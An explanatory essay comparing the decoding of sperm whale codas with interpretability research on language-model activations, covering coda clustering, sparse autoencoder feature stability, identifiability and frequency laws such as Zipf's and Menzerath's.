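# Decoding without parallel texts: sperm whale codas and the internal representations of AI models

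## Codas, activations and the missing dictionary

Sperm whales exchange codas, patterned series of clicks that usually last under two seconds. Biologists have studied codas since the 1970s and can sort them by rhythm, but they still cannot say what most of them mean. People who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, converts text into long lists of numbers, known as activations, and computes its reply from them. Anyone with the model's files can print out all of these numbers, but nobody has a key to what they stand for.

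Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, now shares several methods and even a few people with coda research. Neither field has a parallel text like the one used to decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs, which gave the same content in a language the decipherers could already read. This similarity is a reason to try a method from one field in the other, but it isn't evidence that the method will work there, let alone that clicks and activations are the same sort of thing.

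### Codas and the whales that make them

A sperm whale clicks by forcing air past a pair of lips inside its nose. It uses some clicks as sonar to find prey in the dark and groups others into codas. According to *Cetacean Translation Initiative* (Andreas, Beguš and colleagues, 2021), whales produce codas mostly while they socialise near the surface, as they begin a deep dive and as they come back up, but not while they forage at depth.

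The basic measurement is the inter-click interval, the time from the start of one click to the start of the next, so a five-click coda is recorded as four numbers. Researchers group codas with similar intervals into types, whose names describe only their rhythm. In the notation of Gero, Whitehead and Rendell (2016), in *Individual, unit and vocal clan level identity cues in sperm whale codas*, 5R is five regularly spaced clicks, and 1+1+3 is a click, a pause, a click, a pause, and then three clicks in quick succession. A D marks intervals that shrink through the coda, and a small number at the end separates types with the same rhythm but different lengths (5R2 is a slower 5R1). Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, count around 150 types worldwide and 21 in the Caribbean, though they argue that the types break down into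 smaller parts.

Sperm whales trade codas in duet-like sequences, over distances from metres to kilometres. Andreas and colleagues describe "apparent turn-taking", with one whale answering another within two seconds and often overlapping it. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, compared the timing in Sharma and colleagues' public recordings with artificially rearranged versions, in which any coordination between whales would be accidental. Overlap was more common in the real recordings (25.4% of neighbouring pairs of codas, against about 16%). Prompt replies from another whale, begun after the first coda had ended, were rarer (13.6% against 23.4%). So these whales seem either to overlap each other or to wait longer than people usually do in conversation. The result assumes that the whales were within about 750 metres of one another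 on average, since sound takes time to travel through water, but it is a reason to be careful about calling these exchanges conversations.

### Who is calling

Most of what researchers know about the function of codas concerns the layers of sperm whale society, which Whitehead (2024) describes in *Sperm whale clans and human societies*. The base layer is the social unit, ten or so females and their offspring, who travel together and babysit one another's calves. Units join other units for hours or days, but only within their clan, a much larger population whose members share a dialect of codas. Off the Galápagos in the 1980s and 1990s, for example, some units made mostly codas with evenly spaced clicks, while others put a pause before the last click. The two kinds of unit used the same waters but never grouped together. The clans' nuclear DNA was remarkably similar, so the young presumably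 learn the dialect from the females around them. Whitehead estimates that the average Pacific clan has very roughly 20,000 females.

The Caribbean has at least two clans. Gero, Bøttcher and colleagues (2016), in *Socially segregated, sympatric sperm whale clans in the Atlantic Ocean*, found that they share the same waters but keep apart socially. The more common clan, known as EC1, makes the 1+1+3 coda.

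Gero, Whitehead and Rendell tested whether codas also carry information about the individual whale, using 4,116 codas from nine social units off Dominica. Each click reverberates inside the whale's nose, and the delay between the resulting pulses depends on the animal's size. The researchers assigned 1,502 of the codas to 18 whales based on this delay. They then used a statistical classifier to predict the caller, or the caller's unit, from the inter-click intervals alone, and repeated the test with shuffled labels to measure how accurate guessing would be.

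Four of the nine units had a four-click coda of their own, and the classifier identified the correct unit from four-click codas 88% of the time, compared with 54% with shuffled labels. The informative type for identifying individuals was 5R1. The classifier identified the correct whale for 73%, 78% and 83% of these codas in three units. The 83% is probably the weakest result, because shuffled labels in that unit already gave 73%, compared with 54% and 51% in the other two. The 1+1+3 coda, which made up 39% of all codas recorded, looked nearly the same from every whale and has dominated recordings in the area for about 30 years.

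Gero and colleagues therefore propose that 5R1 serves to tell individuals apart within a unit, the four-click codas to identify the unit, and 1+1+3 to identify the clan. But in one unit the classifier also beat chance on 1+1+3, with 57% against 37%, so that coda may carry more information about individual identity than the scheme allows.

If a classifier can tell callers apart by their 5R1 codas, the codas contain cues to identity, but they are not necessarily signals. A cue is any feature that lets somebody, including a researcher, tell callers apart, while a signal is a feature that evolved because it helps other whales do so. Footprints, for example, are cues to who walked past, but nobody leaves them as a message. To show that 5R1 is a signal, one would need to know that whales hear the differences the classifier used and act on them. Gero and colleagues therefore call for playback experiments,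 which play calls to the animals and measure their response. The evidence that codas signal identity is stronger for clans. Whitehead reports a Pacific study in which the codas peculiar to a clan differed most between clans that share waters, while codas common to several clans showed no such pattern. One would expect this if clan-specific codas served as badges of membership, though it is still a correlation.

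### Project CETI

Project CETI (Cetacean Translation Initiative) is a nonprofit that uses machine learning and robotics to study the sperm whales off Dominica, with the stated aim of translating their communication. Its roadmap, a 2021 paper by Andreas and colleagues, proposed moored lines of underwater microphones reaching down to about 1,200 metres, suction-cup tags for the whales, and drones in the water and air.

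The project uses so much equipment to capture context, since a recording of clicks alone doesn't show whether the whale was diving, resting or meeting a relative. *An open-source bio-logger for studying cetacean behavior and communication* (Vogt, DelPreto and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's current tag, which records sound on three synchronised microphones (enough to estimate which direction a click came from) along with depth, movement, position, temperature and light. The paper covers 10 deployments on wild whales and 44 hours of recording.

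The sperm whale data are tiny by the standards of machine learning. Sharma and colleagues worked with 8,719 codas, recorded between 2005 and 2018 from at least 60 whales. (This figure counts every coda in the collection, though Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Talk to the Animals?* gives it as the number of *distinct* codas.) The roadmap compares a whale dataset of fewer than ten thousand data points with the more than 100 billion used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

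### Activations, layers and features

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a change to every list, partly from that list and partly from the lists at earlier tokens, and adds the change to the list. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls the result a running sum. An activation is the list after a given layer at a given token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers in the middle, between the words that go in and the words that come out. The model uses the activation after the final layer to compute which token should come next.

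Real activations run to thousands of numbers, but four are enough to show how researchers handle them. Take the activation

(2, −1, 3, 0.5)

and suppose that somebody proposes the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) as a feature, meaning a pattern in activations that serves as a unit of what the network represents. To measure how strongly the feature is present, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. To strengthen it, add the direction to the activation twice over. That gives (3.2, −1, 4.6, 0.5), where the same sum comes to 5.6, and the later layers carry on computing from the altered list. This is an intervention. Neither the first number nor the third is the feature by itself; it is the combination that counts, and nothing in the four numbers marks this combination out from any other. Somebody has to find it, much as somebody had to decide that 1+1+3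 was a type.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, go through the best-known real case, a feature that Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and under roundabout descriptions, and also when the input was a picture of the bridge. That much would fit a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks. So Templeton and colleagues checked that the strongest activity came only with this particular bridge, and it did. Then they intervened. With the feature fixed at ten times its usual maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. (Without the change, it answered that it had no physical form.)

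A sceptic could accept all of this and still hesitate to say that the feature is *about* the bridge. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, and correlation alone does not make them representations. They think the intervention goes a good way towards answering this objection, at least on some theories of what a concept is.

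### What the Rosetta stone supplied

The Rosetta Stone, found in Egypt in 1799, carries a decree of 196 BC in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. Scholars could read the Greek, so the stone gave them a parallel text, the same content in a known and an unknown language. This was less than a dictionary, but it was enough to start from. The decree honours King Ptolemy V, so his name should appear in the hieroglyphs about as often as in the Greek. A scholar who guessed which signs spelled it could test the guess on the rest of the inscription.

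No parallel text exists for codas. With activations, people can read the model's input and output, but the input is not a translation of the activation. A layer may discard part of what the text contained or add something the text never stated, such as an estimate of the writer's age, and researchers want to find out whether it has done so.

It is not obvious when a species' communication counts as decoded. Keen (2024), in *Field Notes*, reports on a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute where some 50 researchers, writers and artists tried to settle this question and left with a draft list of criteria.

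Part of the trouble is that "decoding" covers at least three questions. We can ask what the units are, what a unit does to its receiver, and what it refers to (its referent). It is possible to have good answers to the first two and none to the third. One example is dogs that press buttons with recorded words, which Pilcher (2026) describes in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*. The units are known because people chose them. The effects are also fairly clear, since many dogs look to the door on hearing "outside", whoever pressed the button. Critics reply that this does not tell us what the word means to the dog. It might mean the garden, the walk, or just the thing that comes before the door opens.

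Sperm whale research has the same gap. *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (Kemeny, July 2026) reports a Project CETI study of nearly 1,400 codas from 15 tagged whales. When ship noise was present, the whales shortened their codas and changed the mix of codas they used. David Gruber, who founded the project, asked whether they were talking about the boats or whether the noise was simply changing how they called. The study's data cannot distinguish these explanations, and the study did not measure how the changed codas affect whales that hear them, so the second and third questions are both open here. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) states that the social meaning of codas, especially clan identity, is well documented, but that nobody has yet established a referential meaning.

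### Unequal access

Experiments are much easier to run on neural networks than on whales. Beckmann and Queloz point out that researchers can measure a language model completely, repeat an experiment exactly and manipulate the model at will, which they cannot do with a brain. Researchers who want to play calls to whales must first find the whales. The roadmap also describes harder problems. Researchers must know which call to play and in what situation, reproduce it well enough, and recognise a response, which requires knowing what the whales would have done without the playback. Sharma and colleagues add that the eastern Caribbean population is extremely vulnerable and that such experiments could have long-term effects on it.

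Researchers studying whales have one advantage. A coda has a beginning and an end, and other whales hear it, so researchers could in principle watch how a listener behaves. The receiver of an activation is the next layer of the model, so the activation's effect on its receiver can only be a change in later computation and, in the end, in the output. This difference remains even when the same words describe an experiment in both fields.

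The two fields are connected partly through researchers who work in both. Jacob Andreas and Antonio Torralba, who co-wrote the roadmap and the 2024 coda study, also work on interpreting neural networks. They helped write *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced a procedure for describing a single neuron in an image network in English. The procedure takes the parts of images that make the neuron active and searches for the description that is most informative about them. Researchers can always show such a network another image, but the coda study had only recordings to work with. Sharma and colleagues ran no playbacks and do not say what any coda means.

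## Finding the units: clustering codas and decomposing activations

Researchers have to decide what a code's units are before they can ask what it means. Sharma and colleagues tried to do this for the codas of the EC1 clan, and interpretability researchers try to do it for model activations, mostly with sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of the correct units in either case, so it is hard to tell whether a finding reflects the code or is a side effect of the method.

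### Rhythm, tempo, rubato and ornaments

Biologists had already sorted the Caribbean codas into 21 types, but codas of the same type still differ from one another. Sharma and colleagues asked whether a few simpler features could explain both the types and the differences within them. They had the inter-click intervals of 8,719 codas. For 3,948 of these, which came from tags on the whales, they also knew who had called and when, so they used this smaller set for questions about sequences. (They left out codas of more than ten clicks, under 5% of the total.)

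A coda's tempo is its total duration, which is the sum of the intervals between its clicks. Its rhythm is the pattern left after dividing each interval by that duration. For example, an invented 1+1+3 coda with intervals of 0.28, 0.28, 0.07 and 0.07 seconds lasts 0.70 seconds and has the rhythm (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). A slower version with intervals of 0.48, 0.48, 0.12 and 0.12 seconds lasts 1.20 seconds, so it has a different tempo but the same rhythm. Five evenly spaced clicks lasting 0.70 seconds would share the first coda's tempo, but their rhythm would be (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

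Real codas are less tidy, so the researchers needed categories. A smoothed histogram of all the durations had five peaks, which they treated as five tempos. For the rhythms, they reused 18 clusters from earlier work by Gero and colleagues.

Duration also varies within a tempo. A whale might repeat the fast coda at 0.70, then 0.73, then 0.76 seconds. Sharma and colleagues call this gradual drift rubato, after the musical term for stretching and squeezing the beat. Successive codas from one whale differed in duration by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 seconds for random pairs of the same rhythm and tempo. The drift also tends to continue in the same direction. Over three codas in a row, the first change in duration correlated with the second at 0.57. This is good evidence that the variation isn't just random error. If durations scattered at random around a fixed value, the correlation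 would be about −0.5, because an unusually long coda would produce a rise followed by a fall.

The remaining feature is the ornament, an extra click at the end of about 4% of codas. The researchers count a final click as an ornament if the coda has one more click than the nearest coda within ten seconds before or after it. Without the extra click, these codas matched the rhythm of their neighbours more closely (a mean squared distance of 0.0034) than the full codas matched the rhythm type suggested by their number of clicks (0.0053).

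Eighteen rhythms, five tempos, three kinds of rubato (lengthening, shortening or steady) and an optional ornament allow 540 possible combinations. Sharma and colleagues report that at least 143 occur frequently. (Some press reports, including one in The New York Times (2024), give 156.) The old list of 21 types allowed a coda to carry at most five bits of information, or five yes-or-no choices. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a coda could carry up to twice as much, but whales would reach that limit only if they used all the combinations equally often, and they don't. Some rhythms also occur at only one tempo, and for those there is no reason in the recordings to treat rhythm and tempo as separate choices.

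### Whether other whales respond

According to Sharma and colleagues, each of the four features is "sensed and acted upon" by the whales in an exchange. Their evidence for rubato is that whales match the durations of one another's codas. When codas from two whales overlapped, their durations differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for non-overlapping codas of the same rhythm and tempo. Some whales matched a partner's duration while using a different number of clicks, so they were not just copying the whole coda.

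The researchers looked at whether, after a coda from the leading whale, a second whale joined in, paused, or stopped for the rest of the exchange. The odds of such a change were 1.56 times as high when the coda had an ornament as when it didn't.

These are correlations, and I don't think they rule out more ordinary explanations. Two whales in the same situation might slow down together without either listening to the other's tempo. Ornaments are also more common at the beginning and end of a whale's run of codas, when a partner might be joining or leaving anyway. I think the matching of durations is the better evidence of the two, but showing that a feature is "acted upon" requires an experiment that changes only that feature.

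### Choosing the clusters

A clustering algorithm groups items that are close together, so the analyst must first choose how to measure distance. One choice is the straight-line distance between two lists of intervals. By that measure, the fast 1+1+3 coda from the example is 0.21 from the evenly spaced coda of the same length and 0.29 from its own slower version, so an algorithm would sooner group it with the evenly spaced coda, even though the slower version has the same rhythm. Dividing each interval by the coda's duration changes the distances to 0.30 and zero. Gero and colleagues clustered the intervals without dividing them by duration, which is why their 21 types include both 5R1 and the slower 5R2.

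Analysts also have to choose how many clusters to use. In k-means, a common method, they set this number, k, and the algorithm places k centres so that codas lie as near as possible to one of them. Rendell and Whitehead (2003), in *Comparing repertoires of sperm whale codas*, tried several ways of choosing k. One standard criterion gave no clear value, while another worked satisfactorily. People who sorted the codas themselves did not produce consistent results. Rendell and Whitehead advise checking that the clusters are sensible whichever method is used, since the best method probably depends on the data.

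Gero and colleagues used an algorithm called OPTICS, which doesn't require choosing the number of clusters, k, in advance. It arranges the codas so that close neighbours sit next to each other, then starts a new cluster wherever the density drops by a set percentage. The researchers chose 4% because the result best fitted the clusters they could see in a plot, so the cut-off still depended on human judgement. OPTICS can also leave codas unclassified, and it did so for 5.9% of them.

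The same algorithm classified a much smaller share of codas from the Pacific. In *Cultural turnover among Galápagos sperm whales*, it sorted only 4,091 of 17,045 codas (24%) into 27 types. The types remained stable when the researchers varied the settings, but they describe only the most stereotyped quarter of the codas.

Timing also leaves out how the clicks sound, including the vowel-like patterns that other researchers have reported. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, therefore clustered 1,952 codas by sound, using audio networks trained on other recordings. They settled on 12 forms of click and 32 forms of whole coda. At first the clusters changed when the same recordings were stored in a different order, so they sorted the files into one arbitrary order before every run. The groups then came out identical each time, but a different order might still have given different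 groups. Sinha and Chavan say that this repeatability does not establish that the clusters are biological categories.

Researchers who agree on the clusters can still disagree about whether two of them are different calls. A reviewer of *Evidence of social learning across symbolic cultural barriers in sperm whales* argued that the codas of different groups are accents (varieties of the same call) rather than dialects. The reviewer also objected to calling them symbolic, since on this view a coda only indicates the caller's group. The researchers replied that they respected the disagreement, and kept "symbolic" in the title.

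### Is it a phonetic alphabet?

Sharma and colleagues call their chart of rhythms and tempos a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet", by analogy with the International Phonetic Alphabet. That alphabet arranges human speech sounds by features such as where in the mouth a speaker makes them and whether the vocal cords vibrate. A few features combine to produce many speech sounds, much as rhythm, tempo, rubato and ornamentation combine to produce many codas.

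The name drew objections. Language Log's *A new look at sperm whale communication* called it "a bit much", even in quotation marks. In The New York Times, the whale researcher Taylor Hersh suggested that codas may be closer to music than to language. A more specific difficulty is that nobody has shown that changing a coda's tempo matters to a whale the way changing *p* to *b* matters to an English speaker, for whom "pat" and "bat" are different words. Linguists use such differences to identify the basic sounds of a language.

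*Using Rhythmic Notation and Musical Analysis on Animal Communication* reports that 82.1% of the notes in transcribed codas belonged to phrases that recurred elsewhere, close to the 88.8% in human music and far above the 9.5% in random rhythms. People often reused phrases shorter than a bar in the human music, but every recurring phrase in the codas came from the repetition of a whole rhythm type. This fits the idea that a coda's rhythm is a unit, but gives no sign that whales rearrange smaller segments the way people rearrange speech sounds.

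Sharma and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism in their paper by presenting human-like sequencing of meaningless elements into meaningful ones only as a possibility. Robert Seyfarth, a psychologist outside the project, was similarly cautious in MIT News' *Exploring the mysterious alphabet of sperm whales*. He called the details of the combinations "tantalizing", but said that researchers particularly want to know whether listeners recognise the rules. On the published evidence, "feature chart" would be a safer name than "alphabet".

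### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

With activations, researchers also want to explain many patterns with a limited set of parts. A network may represent more features than an activation has numbers, provided that only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them. Its encoder converts an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Its decoder stores a direction for each feature, multiplies each direction by its strength, and adds up the results (plus a constant) to get a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

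loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, scaled by λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and a dictionary has three features: "blue" with direction (1, 0), "square" with direction (0, 1), and "blue square" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation equals both 3 × blue + 4 × square and 5 × blue square, so the reconstruction error is zero either way. But with λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training pushes towards "blue square" even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

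Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use the example of coloured shapes, such as blue squares, to explain what may go wrong as dictionaries grow. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary needs only six features, one for each colour and each shape, and two are active for any input. A dictionary with nine features can instead have one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. This is sparser, but the dictionary no longer has separate features for colour and shape.

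### Different seeds, different features

Training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If sparse autoencoders find a network's own features, the directions they learn should change little when the seed changes. Researchers check this by comparing directions from different runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example above, "blue square" has a similarity of 0.8 with "square" and 0.6 with "blue".

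Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the data and their order the same and changed only the random seed. They paired up the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the runs shared 42% of about 32,000 features. In the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, they shared only 30%. With nine runs on the small model, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. Many of these had convincing English descriptions, so a convincing description doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run.

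Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's results may come from the smaller dictionary and a looser rule for matching features, which compares only decoder directions.

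Stability also depends on the type of sparse autoencoder. The table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results for types with similar numbers of active features. JumpReLU learns how strong each feature must be to count as active, and HierarchicalTopK trains for several values of *k* at once. "Variation explained" is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Type | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
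|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty, as in the loss above | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type here has the worst reconstruction, so choosing a method on stability alone would be a mistake. But the trade-off may be avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained briefly starting from them. The result was more stable and reconstructed almost as well as before.

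More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Removing these features harmed the network's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region, so they were not just noise. Similarly, one run might describe positions on a map by north and east, and another by north-east and south-east. Both pairs span the same plane, even though they have no direction in common. Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared almost perfectly across runs, while the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time.

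The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs with a run on 500 million tokens. For one type of sparse autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched those from the large run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet reconstruction was already close to that of the large run. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the individual features are the right ones.

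### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain every feature in its simplest form. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others made it worse because they duplicated what was already there. The larger dictionaries therefore did not simply add the features that the smaller ones lacked.

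Leask and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the feature directions themselves. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task, and doubt that larger dictionaries will produce one correct list of features.

The share of features that reappear when the dictionary size changes varies by layer. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared two dictionaries, one twice the size of the other, in a model trained on molecules. Over 80% of the smaller dictionary's features had a near-identical counterpart in the larger one (a similarity above 0.9) in the first layer, compared with 55–65% in deeper layers. But Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared features across seeds in GPT-2, found that they generally became more stable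 in later layers.

### Why the data cannot settle it alone

Disentanglement is the attempt to learn a representation in which each number tracks one of the separate factors behind the data, such as an object's colour or size. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible from unlabelled data alone, without assumptions about the data and the method. Their proof is a reason to expect trouble in finding the units of codas or activations.

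Suppose that two factors, *a* and *b*, vary independently, each following the same bell curve. Now define

*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2.

These new factors are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes *a* with *b*. The pair *u* and *v* could produce any dataset that *a* and *b* could, with exactly the same probability, so no algorithm can determine from the data alone which pair is the original. Locatello and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, because one can reshape each factor into a bell curve, mix them as above, and reshape the results back.

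They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the seed and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels, they had no reliable way to pick out the good runs.

The theorem does not directly cover sparse autoencoders, so it does not show that they must fail. Its proof assumes a kind of distribution that a feature lacks if it is exactly zero most of the time. Sparsity is an extra assumption that can make the problem solvable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that older sparse decomposition methods often have a single solution, apart from the order and sign of the features. But researchers still have to check that the assumptions hold for real activations. For instance, if two features always occur together, reconstruction cannot separate them without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In the artificial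 data of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), even features that only tended to occur together became partly mixed in the learned directions.

Codas can also be described in more than one way. Instead of a duration and four fractions, one can describe the fast 1+1+3 coda by its first gap, 0.28 seconds, and the ratios of all the gaps to it, (1, 1, 0.25, 0.25). This loses no information, but "tempo" now means the length of the first gap. The evenly spaced coda of the same duration has a first gap of 0.175 seconds, so the two codas no longer share a tempo. We can't tell from isolated codas which description is closer to what whales control. The matching between whales can help, because it suggests that they attend to total duration even when the clicks differ. That argument would be stronger if total duration were compared directly with alternatives such as the first gap.

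### Stable units and the user's own units

Rerunning a method to check whether it finds the same units works equally well for codas and activations. For codas, one could repeat the search for tempos with different amounts of smoothing and different subsets of whales, and count how often five peaks appear. It would be better to leave out all of a whale's codas than single codas, since codas from the same animal resemble one another. If a tempo disappeared when one whale was left out, it would be a poor candidate for a unit of the clan's code.

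A unit that passes may still not be one that the whale or the network uses. English speakers pronounce the *p* in "pin" with a puff of air and the *p* in "spin" without one. An algorithm could reliably separate the two, but English speakers treat them as the same sound. In Thai, the same difference distinguishes words. Recordings would contain the difference in both languages, so finding out whether it matters would require studying the listeners. A method may also make the same mistake every time. The penalty that favours "blue square" does so with any seed, and a coda type based on timing omits the sound of the clicks, however often that type recurs.

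Interpretability researchers can remove a feature and check whether the network's predictions get worse, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. They also found that stable features mostly disappeared when they repeated the procedure on an untrained network. Coda researchers don't yet have a comparable way to test a proposed unit on whales.

Some questions can be answered without finding the right units. Gero and colleagues compared the repertoires of social units both by coda type and by the raw intervals, and found consistent differences either way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) similarly tests whether two networks solve a task in the same way, without first identifying how they solve it. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions to a small puzzle about lists of numbers and made 100 variants of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four solutions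 based on sorting scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, and 0.01 when compared with the two based on counting. The method distinguished the two approaches using the networks' internal representations, without a dictionary of features for either.

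## Frequency laws, predictability and null models

Researchers can look for structure in a code without knowing what any of it means. They can count how often each unit occurs, measure how long it lasts, or check whether one unit helps to predict the next. But such measures rarely come out at exactly zero, even on noise, so to interpret a result, researchers need to know what result the same method gives when there is nothing to find. They get that comparison from a null model, a process that lacks the property under test but otherwise resembles the real data.

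### Three laws from linguistics

Zipf's law of word frequency relates how common a word is to its rank, where the most common word has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on:

*f*(*r*) = *C*/*r*

Here *f*(*r*) is the frequency of the word with rank *r*, and *C* is a constant. The second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, and the third most common occurs a third as often. Animal calls are usually more repetitive than language. According to *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song*, a more flexible version of the law by Benoit Mandelbrot fits them better. It adds two constants, *a* and *b*, so that *f*(*r*) = *C*/(*r* + *b*)^*a*.

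Zipf's law of abbreviation is the tendency for common units to be shorter than rare ones. It has no fixed formula, so researchers test for a negative correlation between frequency and length.

Menzerath's law is the tendency for longer sequences to have shorter parts. If a sequence has *x* parts with an average length of *y*, then

*y* = *a* · *x*^*b*, with *b* below zero.

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, ln *y* = ln *a* + *b* ln *x*, and *b* is its slope.

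Suppose an animal makes 125 calls of four types, which occur 60, 30, 20 and 15 times. These counts fit Zipf's law of word frequency exactly, since they are 60 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the four types last 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 seconds respectively, the calls also follow the law of abbreviation, because the more frequent types are shorter, and the animal spends 40 seconds calling. If the durations were reversed, the same calls would take 60 seconds. Under Menzerath's law, each part of a sequence of *n* parts lasts *a* times *n* to the power *b*. If *a* is 0.4 seconds and *b* is −0.5, each part lasts 0.2 seconds in a four-part sequence and 0.1 seconds in a sixteen-part sequence.

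### The laws in whales

Humpback whales learn their long songs from one another. The songs have no marked words to count, so Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, borrowed a method from research on how babies find words in speech. The method uses transitional probability, the chance that one sound follows another. For example, if a cry follows 90% of moans but a whistle follows only 20% of cries, the drop suggests that the moan and cry form a unit that ends before the whistle. In eight years of recordings, the frequencies of the resulting units followed a power law, as word frequencies do. In *Hallmark of human language found in humpback whale song*, Arnon suggests that whales may learn their songs by tracking the same drops in probability, but testing this would require a study of how whales learn.

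Mason Youngblood studied the other two laws in a paper published in Science Advances the same week, as National Geographic's *What the science of baby-speak can tell us about whale songs* reports. Youngblood compared 65,511 sequences from 16 species of whales, dolphins and porpoises with speech in 51 languages. Eleven of the 16 species followed Menzerath's law.

For sperm whales, one of the eleven species, each sequence is a coda and its parts are the inter-click intervals. Codas with more clicks had shorter intervals, with a slope of −0.23 on a scale that adjusts for how much each species varies. Across the 51 languages, the slopes for speech sounds within words ranged from −0.21 to 0.03. By this measure, codas follow Menzerath's law more strongly than any of the languages.

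Testing the law of abbreviation requires sound elements that researchers have sorted into types. The sperm whale data were only lists of intervals, so Youngblood could test the law in just five other species. Humpback and blue whales followed it, while bowhead, sei and killer whales showed no clear effect.

Neither law is universal among animals. *Adherence to Menzerath's Law is the exception (not the rule)* reports that three primate species that sing duets mostly do not follow Menzerath's law. Results can also change when researchers pool different kinds of sequence. North Pacific right whales showed a strong effect opposite to Menzerath's law, with longer songs having longer parts. But Youngblood found that this came largely from differences between four song types. Within the types, two slopes were negative, as the law predicts, one was close to zero and one was positive.

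### Random typing and fixed durations

The standard objection to reading much into Zipf's law is that random typing follows it too. For example, a monkey could type at random on two letter keys and a space bar, hitting each a third of the time. If a word is any string of letters between two spaces, each one-letter word makes up 1/6 of all the words, each two-letter word 1/18, and each three-letter word 1/54. An extra letter makes a word three times rarer but doubles the number of different words. The two one-letter words take ranks 1 and 2, the four two-letter words ranks 3 to 6, and the eight three-letter words ranks 7 to 14. Frequency therefore falls with rank *r* roughly as 1/*r*^1.58. With 26 letters the exponent is 1.01, close to the value of 1 in Zipf's law. The monkey's typing also follows the law of abbreviation, because its shorter words are more common.

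One reply is that the monkey's word frequencies fall in steps, because all its words of a given length are equally common. In English, "the" is far more common than "ohm". Another is that people choose words from a vocabulary they already know, so random typing cannot explain why they use some words more than others. A third is that the letters in the monkey's words do not predict one another, whereas Arnon and colleagues built their units from sounds that do.

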